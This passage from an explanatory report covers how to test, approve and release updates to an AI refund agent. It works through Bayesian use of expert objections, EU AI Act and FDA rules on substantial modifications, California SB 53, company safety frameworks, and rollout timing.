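Human approval also needs testing. Srivastava counts it as a safeguard only if the reviewers catch planted errors at a normal workload and have the power to stop the action. The shop could add ten deliberately wrong refunds to the payments awaiting staff approval, make sure none of the ten can be paid out, and count how many the staff catch.

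When a version scores well but experts doubt it, the decision-maker should check whether the tests measured what worries the experts. Lin and colleagues point out that a measurement can be accurate without measuring the ability in question. They also note that the company running a system often has the best data about it and an interest in the result, so someone outside the team should be able to check how the company reached its figures.

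If the tests are relevant, the shop can combine their results with experts' objections. Suppose 5% of new versions have a serious fault, and the tests catch half of these and pass every good version. A version that passes has about a 2.6% chance of a serious fault. Suppose also that experts object to 60% of faulty versions and 10% of good ones, regardless of the test results. If they object to a version that passed, its chance of a serious fault rises to about 14%.

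If a serious fault costs $10,000, the expected loss rises from about $260 to about $1,400. A two-day delay that costs $500 is then worthwhile, provided the extra tests are likely to find the fault. The shop can estimate these rates only if it records every objection, including those that proved unfounded, and what happened afterwards. A practical rule is to pause the release for two days when an expert objects, while the expert supplies example conversations and the team turns them into a test.

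### Laws and company policies on changed systems

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and medical devices. A refund agent would not normally be one. The provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. *Article 43* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

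The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a change after release as substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

A CERRE project that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft applies the definition to a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. If the retailer also starts using the system to choose employees for promotion and analyse videos, the change is probably substantial. If the supplier replaces the underlying model with a newer version, the answer depends largely on whether the original assessment anticipated such updates. A provider can therefore avoid some later assessments by making the first one broader. For most uses the Act lists, including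 hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

When a change requires a new assessment, EU guidance on product rules lets a company keep its test results for the parts that the change doesn't affect, which resembles R-BED's approach. The law is less clear about canaries and A/B tests. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions", and CERRE asks for guidance on which category a limited trial of an updated system belongs to.

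The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that updates an older system every week could therefore bring it under the rules.

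The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale by collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life and, where relevant, studying how it interacts with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 72* sets a deadline of 2 September 2027 for official guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices have some changes authorised in advance. Its final guidance on the method is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). A company with an authorised plan can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and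 Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Other changes may still require a new application.

Such a plan commits the company to its tests before it sees the results, which makes it harder to lower the standard later. It suits predictable changes, such as retraining a program on new X-rays. Replacing a language model is harder to describe in advance, because nobody knows how the next one will behave. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. Other countries may adopt similar plans, since an international forum of regulators has agreed on principles for them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

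California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial. SB 53 therefore leaves more of the definition to the company than the EU Act does, and it requires disclosure rather than a regulator's approval.

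Companies' own frameworks use different triggers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models, smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes in use that mean an earlier safety report no longer applies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which the company has since revised, called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. The six-month rule addressed the build-up of many small changes, a problem R-BED leaves open. Both frameworks concern severe harms, such as help with making weapons, so a fault in a refund agent would not trigger either.

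### Fast repairs and slow faults

Fast release matters most when customers already have a faulty version. Suppose the agent pays three improper $40 refunds a day. A repair that had to follow the five-week schedule for a new model would cost the shop another $4,200 in refunds, compared with about $5 for a repair that took an hour. Frequent releases also make faults easier to trace because each release contains fewer edits. At four edits per working day, a weekly release contains about 20 and a monthly one about 80.

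The shop should roll back first if it can. If it can't, an emergency repair might need only the quick checks, the test written from the incident, and a replay of known attacks. The full nightly suite would follow, and the approval would expire the next morning unless the repair passed it. Skipping the full suite would be risky because a repair can expose another fault, as Anthropic's compiler fix did in August 2025.

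Some faults, such as disputed refunds, take weeks to appear, so it is better to release early to a small group and expand slowly. Slower release helps reveal these faults only if people are using the new version and someone is measuring the results. If a finished version waits unused for a month, the shop gets no evidence about disputed refunds.

The shop has too few customers for this. If it released a version every week and watched each one for four weeks, it would have four new versions in use alongside the established one. With 5% of customers on each, a new version would handle only about 500 conversations in those four weeks. A fault that affected one conversation in 200 would appear two or three times, too few to distinguish it from ordinary mistakes. The shop should reserve the four-week watch for changes whose harm may appear late, such as a new model or payment tool, and release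 simple wording changes to all customers after a few days.
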